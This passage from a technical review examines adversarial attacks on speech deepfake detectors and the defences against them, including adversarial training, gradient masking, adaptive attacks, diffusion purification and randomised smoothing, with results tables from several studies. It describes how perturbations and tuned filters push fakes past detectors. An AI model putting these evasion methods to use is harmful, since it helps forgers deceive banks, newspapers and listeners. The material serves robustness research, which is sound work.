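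Suppose synthetic speech carries a faint pattern that adds 0.002 to each of the 64,000 samples, in the direction of the weights. The pattern raises the spoof score by 64,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 1.28. A second cue, perhaps a series of clicks, adds 0.02 to only 6,400 samples and also raises the score by 1.28. The two cues are equally useful on unaltered recordings. But an attacker who can change each sample by up to 0.005 can more than erase the faint pattern, while removing only 6,400 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.32 of what the clicks contribute. Adversarial training would keep the weights on the clicks and push the others towards zero. The detector would then miss an unaltered fake that had only the faint pattern.

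This is a particular problem for spoofing detection if, as King's review argues, the best detectors pick up low-level artefacts in the waveform. Faint traces spread over the whole clip are valuable evidence, but a small perturbation can remove them.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many attackers there are. In the earlier example of 1,000 recordings with 50 fakes, an operator using the threshold for unaltered clips would get about 22 false alarms from the original LCNN and 84 from the hardened one. If no clips are perturbed, the hardened detector also misses four fakes instead of one. If all 50 fakes carry white-box perturbations, the original detector misses at least 39 of them on average, and the hardened one could miss as few as six. A bank that expects determined fraudsters might accept the extra false alarms, but a newspaper that mostly checks genuine recordings might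 not, since almost two in three of the hardened detector's alarms would be false even without an attack.

Developers can adjust the balance by training on both kinds of clip and weighting the two losses:

total loss = loss on unaltered clips + γ × loss on perturbed clips

Setting γ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it trades accuracy on unaltered audio for robustness. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *I Can Hear You*. But in an initial study, they had found that standard adversarial training on raw waveforms lowered performance on unaltered audio without improving robustness. They then perturbed only selected frequencies.

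### Detectors built on pretrained encoders

The detectors in the early studies are now outdated. LCNN has fewer than half a million parameters, while current detectors use pretrained encoders with hundreds of millions and have much lower error rates on unaltered speech. Two studies from late 2026 applied adversarial training to current detectors and reached different conclusions about its drawbacks.

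Cui and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the EER on unaltered clips. They kept the Whisper encoder frozen and trained the parts that follow it on about 709,000 clips, adding the loss on each clip to the loss on its perturbed version. The test set included fakes from commercial services that were absent from training. The EER fell from 1.19% to 0.91% when the perturbations were confined to the 4 to 8 kHz band, and to 1.15% when they covered the whole spectrum.

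The researchers credit the restricted band with avoiding the usual trade-off. The band may explain why that version did better than the full-spectrum one, but the full-spectrum version did not raise the EER either, so something else must have prevented the trade-off. The reason could be the small perturbation budget, the frozen encoder, which could not lose what it had learned, or the training set, which was about 28 times as large as that of ASVspoof 2019 LA. The experiments do not separate these explanations. The paper also reports only one result for each setting, so it does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

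Adversarial training also helped against ordinary distortions. With background noise, changed speed and changed volume, the original detector had an EER of 3.57% and the adversarially trained one had an EER of 2.44%. Training on random distortions of the same three types performed worse, with an EER of 4.68% on distorted clips and 2.33% on unaltered ones.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is less clear. An iterative attack raised the EER to 11.42% for the original detector and to only 3.81% for the hardened one. However, the hardened detector also had a new component that picks among compressed versions of the encoder's output, and that component had lowered the clean EER by itself. The paper does not report an attack on a detector with adversarial training alone. The attack budget was also only 0.002, a fifth of the 0.01 used in training, if both refer to the same scale.

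*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) did find a drawback to adversarial training. It tested XLSR-AASIST, which has the same design as the SSL-AASIST model in Gavin_Lee's audit, against Malafide, the filter attack from the ASVspoof 5 challenge. The filter replaces each audio sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours, which changes the spectral shape of the speech. The attacker tunes one filter on a few thousand fakes and can then apply it to any other fake. The attack raised the detector's EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

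To train against this, Alavi replaced the additive perturbation in the inner problem with a filter. The training keeps eight filters, each 257 samples long with a cap on its energy. Four are trained to make fakes look genuine, and four to make genuine speech look fake. Every clip, fake or genuine, passes through a randomly chosen filter. Otherwise the detector could learn that filtered speech is fake, which would look like robustness in a test where only the fakes are filtered.

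After each training step, the method updates the filters once, reusing the gradients already computed to update the detector. An epoch took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 with random filters and 4.4 with standard training. The loss also penalises any change in the detector's internal representation of a clip when the clip is filtered.

The table gives average EERs over five training runs.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | ASVspoof 2019, unaltered | In-the-Wild, unaltered |
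|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| Random filters | 8.7% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 13.2% |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| One-step additive noise | 6.4% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 11.5% |

Random filters gave a good part of the protection on ASVspoof 2019 but almost none on In-the-Wild. As in the linear example, random changes prepare a detector for the average case, not for the worst case that an attacker looks for. Worst-case filters did better, but the attack still made the detector get more than a quarter of its decisions wrong.

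On ASVspoof 2019, training with additive perturbations, the kind used in the older studies, gave nearly the same protection as training with worst-case filters. On In-the-Wild, which is outside the training domain, it left the detector more vulnerable than standard training did. Alavi tried only one untuned setting, so a better version may exist. But the inner problem covers only the changes the developer allows, and filtering is a different kind of change from adding noise. More generally, Kayhan and Yan point out that defences based on retraining are often specific to the attacks seen in training.

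Alavi took the unusual care of recording the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before the results existed. The first hypothesis, that worst-case filters would beat random ones on the average of four test conditions, failed: worst-case filters gave an EER of 6.77% and random ones 5.86%. The second study used smaller energy limits and an attack on In-the-Wild that no model had faced before. Over ten runs, worst-case filters gave an EER of 28.7%, against 36.7% for random filters, and did better in nine of the ten. The only comparison with standard training that Alavi had fixed in advance used the larger limit. In that comparison, adversarial training cut the EER under attack on ASVspoof 2019 from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised the EER on unaltered speech by 1.1 to 3.8 points, depending on the test set. The 5.1% in the table is somewhat optimistic because Alavi chose the smaller limits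 after seeing results on that data. Five new runs gave 7.4%.

Changing how the final version of the detector is chosen was much simpler and did about as well. Training produces a new version after every epoch, and developers usually keep the one with the lowest error on validation clips from the same spoofing systems as the training data. Alavi instead chose the version using clips from other spoofing systems, counting both the ordinary EER and the EER under a short filter attack. The next table compares the two rules on a third group of spoofing systems, from the ASVspoof 5 development data.

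| Training | Usual choice, attacked | Usual choice, unaltered | New choice, attacked | New choice, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4% | 10.5% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Random filters | 33.7% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| One-step additive noise | 33.7% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 7.4% |

With the new rule, the standard detector was about as robust as the one trained on worst-case filters and made half as many errors on unaltered speech. The rule selected the standard detector's first epoch, and across all 48 runs the average selected epoch moved from the seventh to the second. Longer training on ASVspoof 2019 apparently fits the detector more closely to the spoofing systems in that data set, making it less accurate on other fakes and less resistant to filters.

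This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons between hardened and ordinary detectors. Kawa and colleagues, for instance, chose the ordinary LCNN by its accuracy on unaltered validation clips, but chose the hardened one by its accuracy on all the attacks as well. The choice of epoch could explain part of the difference, but hardly a fall from 78.7% to 12.5%. Alavi's own result rests on three runs per setting, and the standard detector's figures come from a longer run than the others. The clips used to choose the epoch and those used for the final test had different speakers and spoofing systems, but both sets came from ASVspoof 5, so some of the gain may be specific to that corpus.

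## Whether the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence

The EER of a hardened detector depends on the attack as well as on the detector. If the person who forged the politician's message knows how the newspaper's detector was hardened, they can look for attacks its training left out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of that defence. The attacker's only limits are those in the threat model, the developer's statement of what the attacker knows and how far they may change the input.

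One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Athalye and colleagues therefore oppose artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes one second on one detector and ten seconds on another, the extra time doesn't make the second detector more robust. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each get a different 30 of the same 100 fakes past a detector. Reported separately, each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both gets 60 fakes through.

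### Gradient masking

Most attacks find a perturbation by following the gradient of the detector's score. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient doesn't help this search even though a successful perturbation exists. The detector then does well in tests that use these attacks but remains easy to fool.

Suppose a detector rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 0.01 before it computes a score. Samples of 0.004 and 0.0041 both become 0, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But raising the sample from 0.004 to 0.006 changes the rounded value from 0 to 0.01, so the rounding makes the attacker's change of 0.002 five times as large.

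Randomness can also mask gradients, because the gradient from one run reflects only one random draw. A long chain of computations, such as repeated denoising, can mask them too, because gradients may shrink to nothing or grow out of control along the way. In either case, an attacker who knows about the defence can use an approximate or averaged gradient instead.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers presented at one machine learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients. On a standard set of small images, an adversarially trained classifier still got 47% right under attack, whereas four of the masked defences got between 0% and 9% right under the same limit on how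 much the attacker could change each image.

Adversarial training can still fail if the attack used in training is weak. One of the seven defences combined it with an input encoding that disrupted gradients, and its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. The adaptive attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking:

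- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Perturbations computed without access to the detector do more damage than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds successful perturbations where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Developers have since used these signs as a test that a defence can pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that a defence can mask its gradients without showing all of the signs, so their absence doesn't rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

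### Testing adversarially trained detectors

Adversarial training changes only a detector's weights. An attacker with white-box access has those weights, so an attack recomputed on the hardened detector is already adaptive. The test can still be too easy if the search is short, the budget is small, or the attacker makes only the kind of change used in training.

Wu and colleagues describe computing perturbations for the original networks, then training, then testing again, but they do not state whether they recomputed the perturbations after hardening. If they reused the old ones, their figures of 92.40% and 98.60% show only that the hardened networks resist attacks computed for the original networks. They also put smoothing filters in front of the networks, explicitly assuming that the attacker was unaware of the filter. Under that assumption, a mean filter raised the accuracy of the unhardened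 VGG network on perturbed clips from 37.06% to 93.95%. But a mean filter only averages neighbouring values, so an attacker who knows about it can compute gradients through it, and the 93.95% is little evidence of how well the filter would work against such an attacker.

Kawa and colleagues describe their later attacks as white-box, meaning computed on the hardened LCNN. They use "adaptive" for the training schedule, not the attacker, and they report no test on a type of attack kept out of training. Their average EER of 12.5% understates the risk, because an attacker would choose the strongest of the nine attacks, which produced an EER of 18.7%.

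Their results include one of the warning signs. The table gives the hardened LCNN's EER at three increasing strengths of each attack, with perturbations computed on the LCNN itself and on SpecRNet, the other small detector.

| Attack | Computed on the hardened LCNN | Computed on SpecRNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 9.9%, 10.8%, 11.4% | 14.7%, 15.2%, 15.6% |
| Iterative | 12.5%, 15.1%, 18.7% | 11.6%, 12.5%, 14.3% |
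| FAB | 9.8%, 11.2%, 12.5% | 10.2%, 11.6%, 12.3% |

An attacker with full access to a detector should do at least as well as one who builds the attack on a different detector. After adversarial training, however, the one-step attack did worse with full access at every strength. Before training, it had done far better with full access, so training seems to have made the gradient at the original clip a poor guide to a large step. The iterative attack partly overcame this and did more damage with full access than when transferred from another detector. It is unknown whether a longer search would do still more damage. Kawa and colleagues used ten steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. The EER was also still rising at the largest budget.

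Cui and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that the detector's training covered only the band from 4 to 8 kHz and who puts the whole perturbation below 4 kHz. The hardened detector's EER rose from 3.81% under the ordinary iterative attack to 7.93% under this one, and the original detector's rose from 11.42% to 22.10%.

However, the aware attacker also had a budget two and a half times as large. The original detector has no protected band to avoid, so its higher EER must come from the budget. The hardened detector's EER rose in almost the same proportion, which suggests that knowing the band added little. Cui and colleagues don't report an attack over the whole spectrum with the larger budget, which would have been a harder test because it allows every change below 4 kHz as well as changes above it.

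They conclude that their detector does not merely rely on gradient masking, but they have too little evidence for that. Their new component makes a hard choice among compressed versions of the encoder's output, which can disrupt gradients, and they report no transfer attack that might reveal masking. Like Wu and colleagues, they also perturbed the spectrogram directly, whereas a forger has to produce a recording.

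Alavi's test is the most demanding of the four. The attacker tuned a new filter against each trained detector, without the fixed energy limit used in training. Half of the attacks used filters of 1,025 samples, four times as long as those in training. On In-the-Wild, the attack raised the EER by 15.1 points after training on worst-case filters and by 24.1 points after training on random ones. Alavi also checked for gradient masking by attacking with filters tuned on the standard detector. These did less damage than direct attacks on all twelve versions trained with filters, so there was no sign of masking in this test.

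Even this attacker had to use one filter for all the fakes. Someone with a single message to disguise could tune a filter to that message, and the best such filter would work at least as well as the shared one.

### SHIELD and attacks aimed at other detectors

In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who use a generator, a neural network trained to alter a fake so that detectors accept it. Three such generators cut the average accuracy of seven detectors on ASVspoof 2019 from 95.49% to 59.77%. The SHIELD defence passes each clip through its own generator and compares the input with the output. The researchers expect a genuine clip to differ from its output and an attacked clip to resemble its output, because an attacked clip already carries a generator's traces.

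SHIELD's accuracy was 98.13% when attack and defence used the same generator design and 98.78% when the designs differed (the "mismatch" setting). Neither result covers an attacker who knows the defence, because the attack generators were trained to fool a group of existing detectors, not SHIELD itself. An adaptive test would train a generator to fool SHIELD, using its output. The classifier also learned to separate genuine clips from attacked ones, and the paper doesn't report SHIELD's accuracy on unattacked fakes.

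In one comparison, Uddin and colleagues ran the defences of Wu and colleagues and of Kawa and colleagues against the same generators. The SENet defence correctly classified 68.34% of ASVspoof 2019 clips and 53.11% of In-the-Wild clips, and the LCNN defence 85.12% and 60.44%. The paper does not describe how the adversarial training was reproduced, but if it was reproduced faithfully, its protection carried over poorly to a kind of attack it had not covered.

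### Purification and the cost of being known

The most detailed adaptive test of a defence for spoofing detectors appears to be that of Kayhan and Yan, published in October 2026. Their system, Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification (DGAP), leaves the detector alone and cleans suspicious recordings before they reach it. The cleaning uses a diffusion model, which first adds noise to the spectrogram x:

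xₜ = √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

The number ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the cleaning gets stronger. If ᾱ is 0.25, the difference between an attacked spectrogram and its original shrinks by half, and added noise covers much of what is left. The model then removes the noise and rebuilds a plausible spectrogram. Strong cleaning also erases the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs, so DGAP tries to use strong cleaning only on attacked clips.

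To find attacked clips, DGAP cleans every clip lightly and measures how far the detector's score for "bona fide" falls. Adversarial perturbations are fragile, so an attacked clip's score should fall sharply. For example, it might drop from 3 to −1, a gap of 4, while an ordinary clip's score drops from 2 to 1.9, a gap of 0.1. DGAP flags a clip if its gap exceeds the average for unattacked clips by a set number of standard deviations, and strongly cleans only the flagged clips. On the development data, strongly cleaning every clip gave AASIST an EER of 6.3% on unaltered audio, compared with 2.3% when only flagged clips were strongly cleaned.

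DGAP flagged 93.0% of the attacked clips and cut AASIST's adversarial EER to 4.25% when the attacker knew the detector but not DGAP. Kayhan and Yan then let the attacker know the whole system, with the same budget. The table compares AASIST's EERs with DGAP and with some of its rivals. The first two columns come from a test with 600 clips of each class, and the last from a test with 120 of each.

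| Defence | Unaltered clips | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17% | 61.92% | 64.17% |
| Quantisation (coarser rounding of samples) | 4.08% | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| Band-pass filter | 2.58% | 8.75% | 23.33% |
| Randomised smoothing | 14.42% | 18.42% | 32.50% |
| DiffPure (same cleaning for every clip) | 4.11% | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| DGAP | 1.83% | 4.25% | 25.00% |

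Against the aware attacker, DGAP's adversarial EER rose almost sixfold, although it stayed far below that of the undefended detector. The share of attacked clips that DGAP flagged fell to 33.3%, because the attacker found perturbations that fooled AASIST while keeping the gap just under the threshold. These clips avoided the strong cleaning, but having to meet both conditions limited the damage the attacker could do.

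Simple quantisation did better than DGAP against the aware attacker, but the difference is ten clips out of 120, and with that sample a figure of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest adversarial EER at 13.33%, one clip better than the next-best results. The attack on that detector was weak, raising the undefended EER only to 23.33%.

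A better attack would probably do more damage to DGAP than Kayhan and Yan's did. Computing exact gradients through the denoising process takes a lot of computation, so their attacker used an approximation that treats the defence as if it left the recording unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works fairly well for simple filters and compression, whose output stays close to the input, but much less well for diffusion models, which alter even clean inputs considerably. The attack on quantisation was therefore probably closer to full strength than the attack on DGAP.

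Results on images point the same way. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports attacks that used the true gradients of three purification defences. Accuracy fell to 33.48% and 24.06% for two of them, well below the figures obtained with approximate gradients, and to 0% for the third. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer search might widen the gap. DGAP's 25.00% is best read as the least that an attacker who knows the defence can achieve, within sampling error.

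Their experiment cannot show whether purification is better than adversarial training, because they assume that the operator cannot retrain the detector, and none of the nine rival defences is adversarial training. Using both may not give more robustness than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues found that an image purifier gave an adversarially trained classifier no extra robustness.

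On one graphics processor, DGAP took about 8 seconds to purify an average unattacked clip and 45 seconds to purify an attacked one. The newspaper could wait that long to check the politician's message, but a bank that has to decide during a call might not be able to.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Every result so far depends on how hard somebody searched. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, gives a guarantee that no search can overturn. The operator makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the verdict that the detector gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the detector gives that verdict with probability p, the verdict cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

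R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

A flat decision boundary shows where the formula comes from. If a clip lies at distance a from the boundary, noise leaves it on the same side with probability p = Φ(a/σ), so a = σΦ⁻¹(p). An attacker has to push the clip that far before half the noisy copies fall on the other side and the majority changes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, because the flat boundary is the worst case.

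With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.0128, which is tiny for audio. Kayhan and Yan's attacker could change each of 64,000 samples by 0.005, and a change of that size has a length of about 1.26. To certify a clip against it, the operator would need σ = 0.54 even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed. The loudest possible sample is 1, so noise at that level would drown out the speech.

The operator also has to estimate p. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same verdict, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. More copies allow a larger radius but take longer to run.

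The guarantee is only that the verdict will stay the same, and a wrong verdict can be certified too. It does not cover a filter whose change exceeds the certified radius, even if the result sounds natural. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) notes that a certificate applies only to the space in which the operator adds the noise, so a radius for spectrogram features does not apply to the recording itself. A given radius is also larger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one, and the paper therefore recommends reporting it relative to the signal.

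Smoothing requires a detector that already works on noisy audio, as *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) notes for speaker recognition. AASIST did not meet this requirement in Kayhan and Yan's test, where smoothing raised its EER on unaltered clips from 1.17% to 14.42%. RawGAT-ST's EER rose only from 1.25% to 1.83%, so the increase depends heavily on the detector. Kayhan and Yan used the detectors as published, measured EERs over 100 noisy copies and reported no certified radii. The speaker recognition study trained its classifier further to make it more robust. Doing the same here might reduce the rise in EER, unless the noise hides the traces that give a fake away.

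Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, offer a different sort of guarantee. They leave the detector unchanged and bound the probability that it misclassifies a clip after a randomly chosen alteration, such as a filter with random settings. Let Z be the probability of "bona fide" that the detector gives an altered genuine clip, so that a value below 0.5 is an error. For any negative number t,

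P(Z < 0.5) ≤ average of e^(t(Z − 0.5))

The inequality holds because the exponential is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever Z is below 0.5. If Z were always 0.9 and t were −20, the bound would be e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. In practice the researchers estimate the average from samples and add a safety margin. The same method can bound how often a detector accepts a particular speech synthesiser's output, which smoothing cannot do.

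This bound applies to filter settings chosen at random. If one setting in 10,000 fools the detector, the probability of error is 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that setting succeeds every time. The bound is useful to a newspaper worried about how transmission alters the voice messages it receives, but it gives little assurance against a forger.

### Compression, noise and watermarks

Recordings also change when nobody is trying to fool a detector. Messaging services compress them, rooms add noise, and publishers embed watermarks. An attacker usually alters only the fakes, but these changes also affect genuine recordings, so they can cause false alarms. Developers can measure the effect of these changes by sampling typical cases, without searching for the worst one.

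Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruptions*, tested ten detectors on 18 kinds of ordinary change to the audio. Most coped well with noise but did worse on modified audio, such as pitch-shifted or time-stretched recordings, and on audio compressed with codecs, especially neural codecs, which encode and rebuild the sound with a neural network. Detectors built on large pretrained speech models generally held up better than older ones. Larger models were more robust, though the gains shrank as size increased.

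Inaudible changes to audio can make a detector less accurate even when they aren't meant to mislead it. In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) hid a short binary message in each clip with a tool that marks the origin of audio. On the logical access data of ASVspoof 2021, this raised AASIST's EER from 11.46% to 30.83% and the EER of a detector built on the pretrained encoder XLS-R from 2.86% to 29.33%. On In-the-Wild, the XLS-R detector's EER rose only from 7.45% to 8.11%.

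Yong and colleagues suggest that the ASVspoof 2021 recordings are more uniform and that detectors rely on subtler cues there, which the watermark disturbs. But seven quite different detectors, with EERs between 2.17% and 11.46% before watermarking, all had EERs between 29.33% and 30.83% afterwards. Such close agreement would be surprising if each detector had lost its own fragile cues. A common cause in the data, or in how the watermarking tool processed it, seems at least as likely.

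Developers often respond to ordinary changes to audio by adding them to the training data. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found in *DeePen* that retraining on known alterations helps against some but not others.

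## Explanations and adversarial training used together

Most researchers have treated explanation and adversarial training as separate remedies. A developer who combined them could analyse a detector to decide what to train against, and could then look inside the hardened detector for better explanations and for signs of an attack. The case for doing this rests on four claims:

1. Analysing a detector reveals cues that an attacker could easily alter.
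2. Training against changes to those cues ends the detector's dependence on them.
3. A hardened detector gives clearer or more faithful attribution maps.
4. Unusual activity inside a detector reveals an attack.

### Finding cues that an attacker could alter

In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang and colleagues analysed RawNet3 and used the result to design their training. They passed clips through a high-pass filter, which removes sound below a chosen frequency, and gradually raised that frequency. RawNet3's accuracy fell sharply only once the filter reached about 4 kHz for genuine speech and about 6 kHz for fakes. The upper part of the spectrum was evidently enough for it to classify most clips correctly.

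The researchers also attacked one frequency band at a time. RawNet3 recognised 75.9% of unaltered fakes, but only 12.3% after an attack that changed only the frequencies from 6 to 8 kHz. Small changes in this band are also hard to hear, which helps a forger. The paper overstates this by calling the high-frequency features themselves imperceptible, since much of the hiss of an "s" lies between 4 and 8 kHz.

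The analysis therefore found a cue in RawNet3 that was easy to alter, but it does not support the paper's further statement that the detector makes no use of low frequencies. The high-pass test shows that the higher frequencies are enough for a verdict, but the detector may still use the lower ones when they are present. The attacks suggest that it does. When a five-step attack could change only the band from 4 to 8 kHz, RawNet3 still recognised 54.9% of genuine clips, compared with 23.8% when the attack could also change the lower half of the spectrum.

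The first version of the paper, from 2024, also covers TE-ResNet, which takes cepstral coefficients instead of the waveform and has a different weak spot. Zhang and colleagues found it most vulnerable at low frequencies. It recognised 43.3% of unaltered fakes, 28.1% after an attack on the 6 to 8 kHz band, and none after an attack on the lowest 2 kHz.

Gavin_Lee found no decisive frequency band in AASIST. Replacing the activity in all of its frequency nodes with activity from the other class moved the output by 0.60 to 0.72, while replacing the most influential single node moved it by only 0.038. A developer hardening AASIST one band at a time would have no obvious band to choose.

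### Training against changes to one band

Zhang and colleagues call their method frequency-selective adversarial training. For each training clip, it works as follows:

1. Compute a spectrogram and separate its magnitude from its phase.
2. Change the magnitude between 4 and 8 kHz in the direction that raises the detector's loss, in two small steps.
3. Recombine the altered magnitude with the original phase and convert the result back into sound.
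4. Train on the original clip and the altered one, giving the loss on the altered clip a weight of 0.1.

If |X| is the magnitude and φ the phase, the altered clip is

x′ = inverse transform of (|X| + Dδ) × e^(jφ)

where δ is the perturbation and D is a mask that equals 1 for the rows of the spectrogram inside the band and 0 elsewhere. With 512 points per transform and 16,000 samples a second, for example, the row for 4 kHz is 4,000 × 512/16,000 = 128, so the mask lets through rows 128 to 256.

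The conversion back into sound means that each perturbation belongs to a recording that could exist, which was not true in some earlier studies. It also lengthens training, which took eight days on one graphics processor, compared with four and a half for ordinary adversarial training and two without adversarial training.

The researchers built a training set, DeepFakeVox-HQ, of about 1.3 million clips, roughly half of them fake. It includes 270,000 high-quality fakes made with recent speech generators. The test set has about 3,000 genuine clips, from celebrity speeches and conversational videos, and 3,000 fakes, some of them taken from social media. In the main experiments, the fakes came only from seven sources absent from the training data.

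The researchers report gains over RawNet3 of 7.7% on unaltered clips and 29.3% on corrupted and attacked ones. These gains reflect two changes to the training, because they also applied random ordinary distortions, such as noise and filters, to the training clips. The table shows the effect of each change separately. Each cell gives the percentage of genuine clips that the detector classified correctly, then the percentage of fakes. The last column averages the results for attacks on four frequency ranges.

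| Training of RawNet3 | Unaltered | Ordinary distortions | Attack on the waveform | Attack on frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 / 75.9 | 94.7 / 55.6 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| Random distortions | 97.6 / 94.7 | 89.9 / 82.6 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| Random distortions and waveform perturbations | 94.7 / 82.5 | 88.1 / 77.2 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| Random distortions and 4–8 kHz perturbations | 97.5 / 96.4 | 94.8 / 83.0 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

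Nearly all of the gain on unaltered clips came from the random distortions. The 7.7% is the rise in average accuracy from 90.3% to 98.0% in the first version of the paper, where random distortions alone reached 97.3%. The final version reports a lower starting accuracy for RawNet3, so the total gain there is 11 points, of which adversarial training accounts for less than one.

Adversarial training mattered much more under attack. Compared with random distortions alone, it raised average accuracy by about 19 points against attacks on the waveform and 32 points against attacks on frequencies. However, a detector trained with waveform perturbations recognised fewer fakes under attack than one trained with random distortions alone. The researchers did not test the 4–8 kHz perturbations without the random distortions, so the table does not show their effect alone.

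### Attacks outside the trained band

Some test attacks went beyond the trained band, covering the whole spectrum or changing the waveform directly. But the attacks in the table above were weak, with only two steps each. The frequency attacks used steps of 0.0004 and a budget of 0.001, a fifth of the training budget. The waveform attacks used steps of 0.00004 and a budget of 0.0001. Two steps cover at most 80% of either budget, so the search could not use the full budget unless it began at a random point.

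The paper's appendix reports attacks with five steps. The figures again give the percentages of genuine clips and of fakes classified correctly.

| What the attacker may change | Random distortions only | With 4–8 kHz perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 kHz | 70.6 / 65.6 | 95.7 / 95.3 |
| 4–8 kHz | 35.4 / 36.3 | 96.2 / 93.4 |
| 2–8 kHz | 12.9 / 22.9 | 83.5 / 82.6 |
| 0–8 kHz | 7.5 / 14.9 | 63.8 / 69.4 |
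| Waveform | 34.4 / 42.4 | 66.7 / 80.9 |

The extra steps made almost no difference to the hardened detector within the trained band, but over the whole spectrum they cut its accuracy from 87.0% to 63.8% on genuine clips and from 86.3% to 69.4% on fakes. Training had moved the weak spot to frequencies below 4 kHz, although the hardened detector was still far better there than the other detector. Five steps is a short search, and a longer one would probably lower the hardened detector's accuracy further.

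Cui and colleagues' mel-band perturbation training (October 2026) follows the same idea with less computation. It changes the input of the Whisper encoder directly, without converting anything back into sound. This input has 80 frequency rows on the mel scale, which gives low frequencies more rows than high ones, so the band from 4 to 8 kHz takes up only about the top quarter.

They did not first analyse which frequencies their own detector used. They justified the band with Zhang and colleagues' finding about RawNet3, but the TE-ResNet result shows that such findings may not apply to other detectors. A comparison of bands supports their choice, at least on unaltered clips. Besides the 4–8 kHz and full-spectrum versions, they trained one against perturbations from 0 to 4 kHz. Its EER of 1.28% was the highest of the three and slightly above the 1.19% of the detector trained without perturbations.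 They did not report how the three versions performed under attack.

Training against perturbations in a detector's most vulnerable band does not guarantee a good result. In the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained TE-ResNet against perturbations from 0 to 4 kHz, where it was weakest. Its average accuracy under attack rose to 62.9%, from 49.8% with random distortions alone, but its accuracy on unaltered clips fell from 71.5% to 62.3%. It recognised 52.4% of genuine clips, down from 86.8%.

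### Whether the dependence ends

The two groups use almost the same training but describe its effect in opposite ways. Cui and colleagues write that the training forces the model to ignore fragile high-frequency artefacts. Zhang and colleagues write that a good detector must keep and protect its high-frequency features because low frequencies alone carry too little information, so they reject the simpler defence of filtering out the high frequencies.

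Accuracy under attack cannot settle this disagreement, because a detector will resist changes to a band if it ignores the band or if it has come to rely on stronger traces there. The linear detector, for example, kept the clicks and dropped the faint pattern. Repeating the high-pass test on the hardened detector would help, as would removing everything above 4 kHz. If the hardened detector no longer depends on the high frequencies, it should do almost as well on the low frequencies alone. Neither paper reports such a test.

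Zhang and colleagues tested 24 ordinary distortions, and aliasing reduced accuracy the most. Aliasing here means lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, which removes high frequencies and adds distortion of its own. Low-pass filters, which also remove high frequencies, were among the other harmful changes. The adversarially trained detector did better than the others under most of these distortions, but the limited evidence suggests that it still relies on high frequencies.

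If the sender's messaging service removed everything above 4 kHz from the politician's message, the newspaper could not assume that a hardened detector would still work, because training against small changes to a cue does not prepare a detector for losing the cue entirely.

### Maps of hardened detectors

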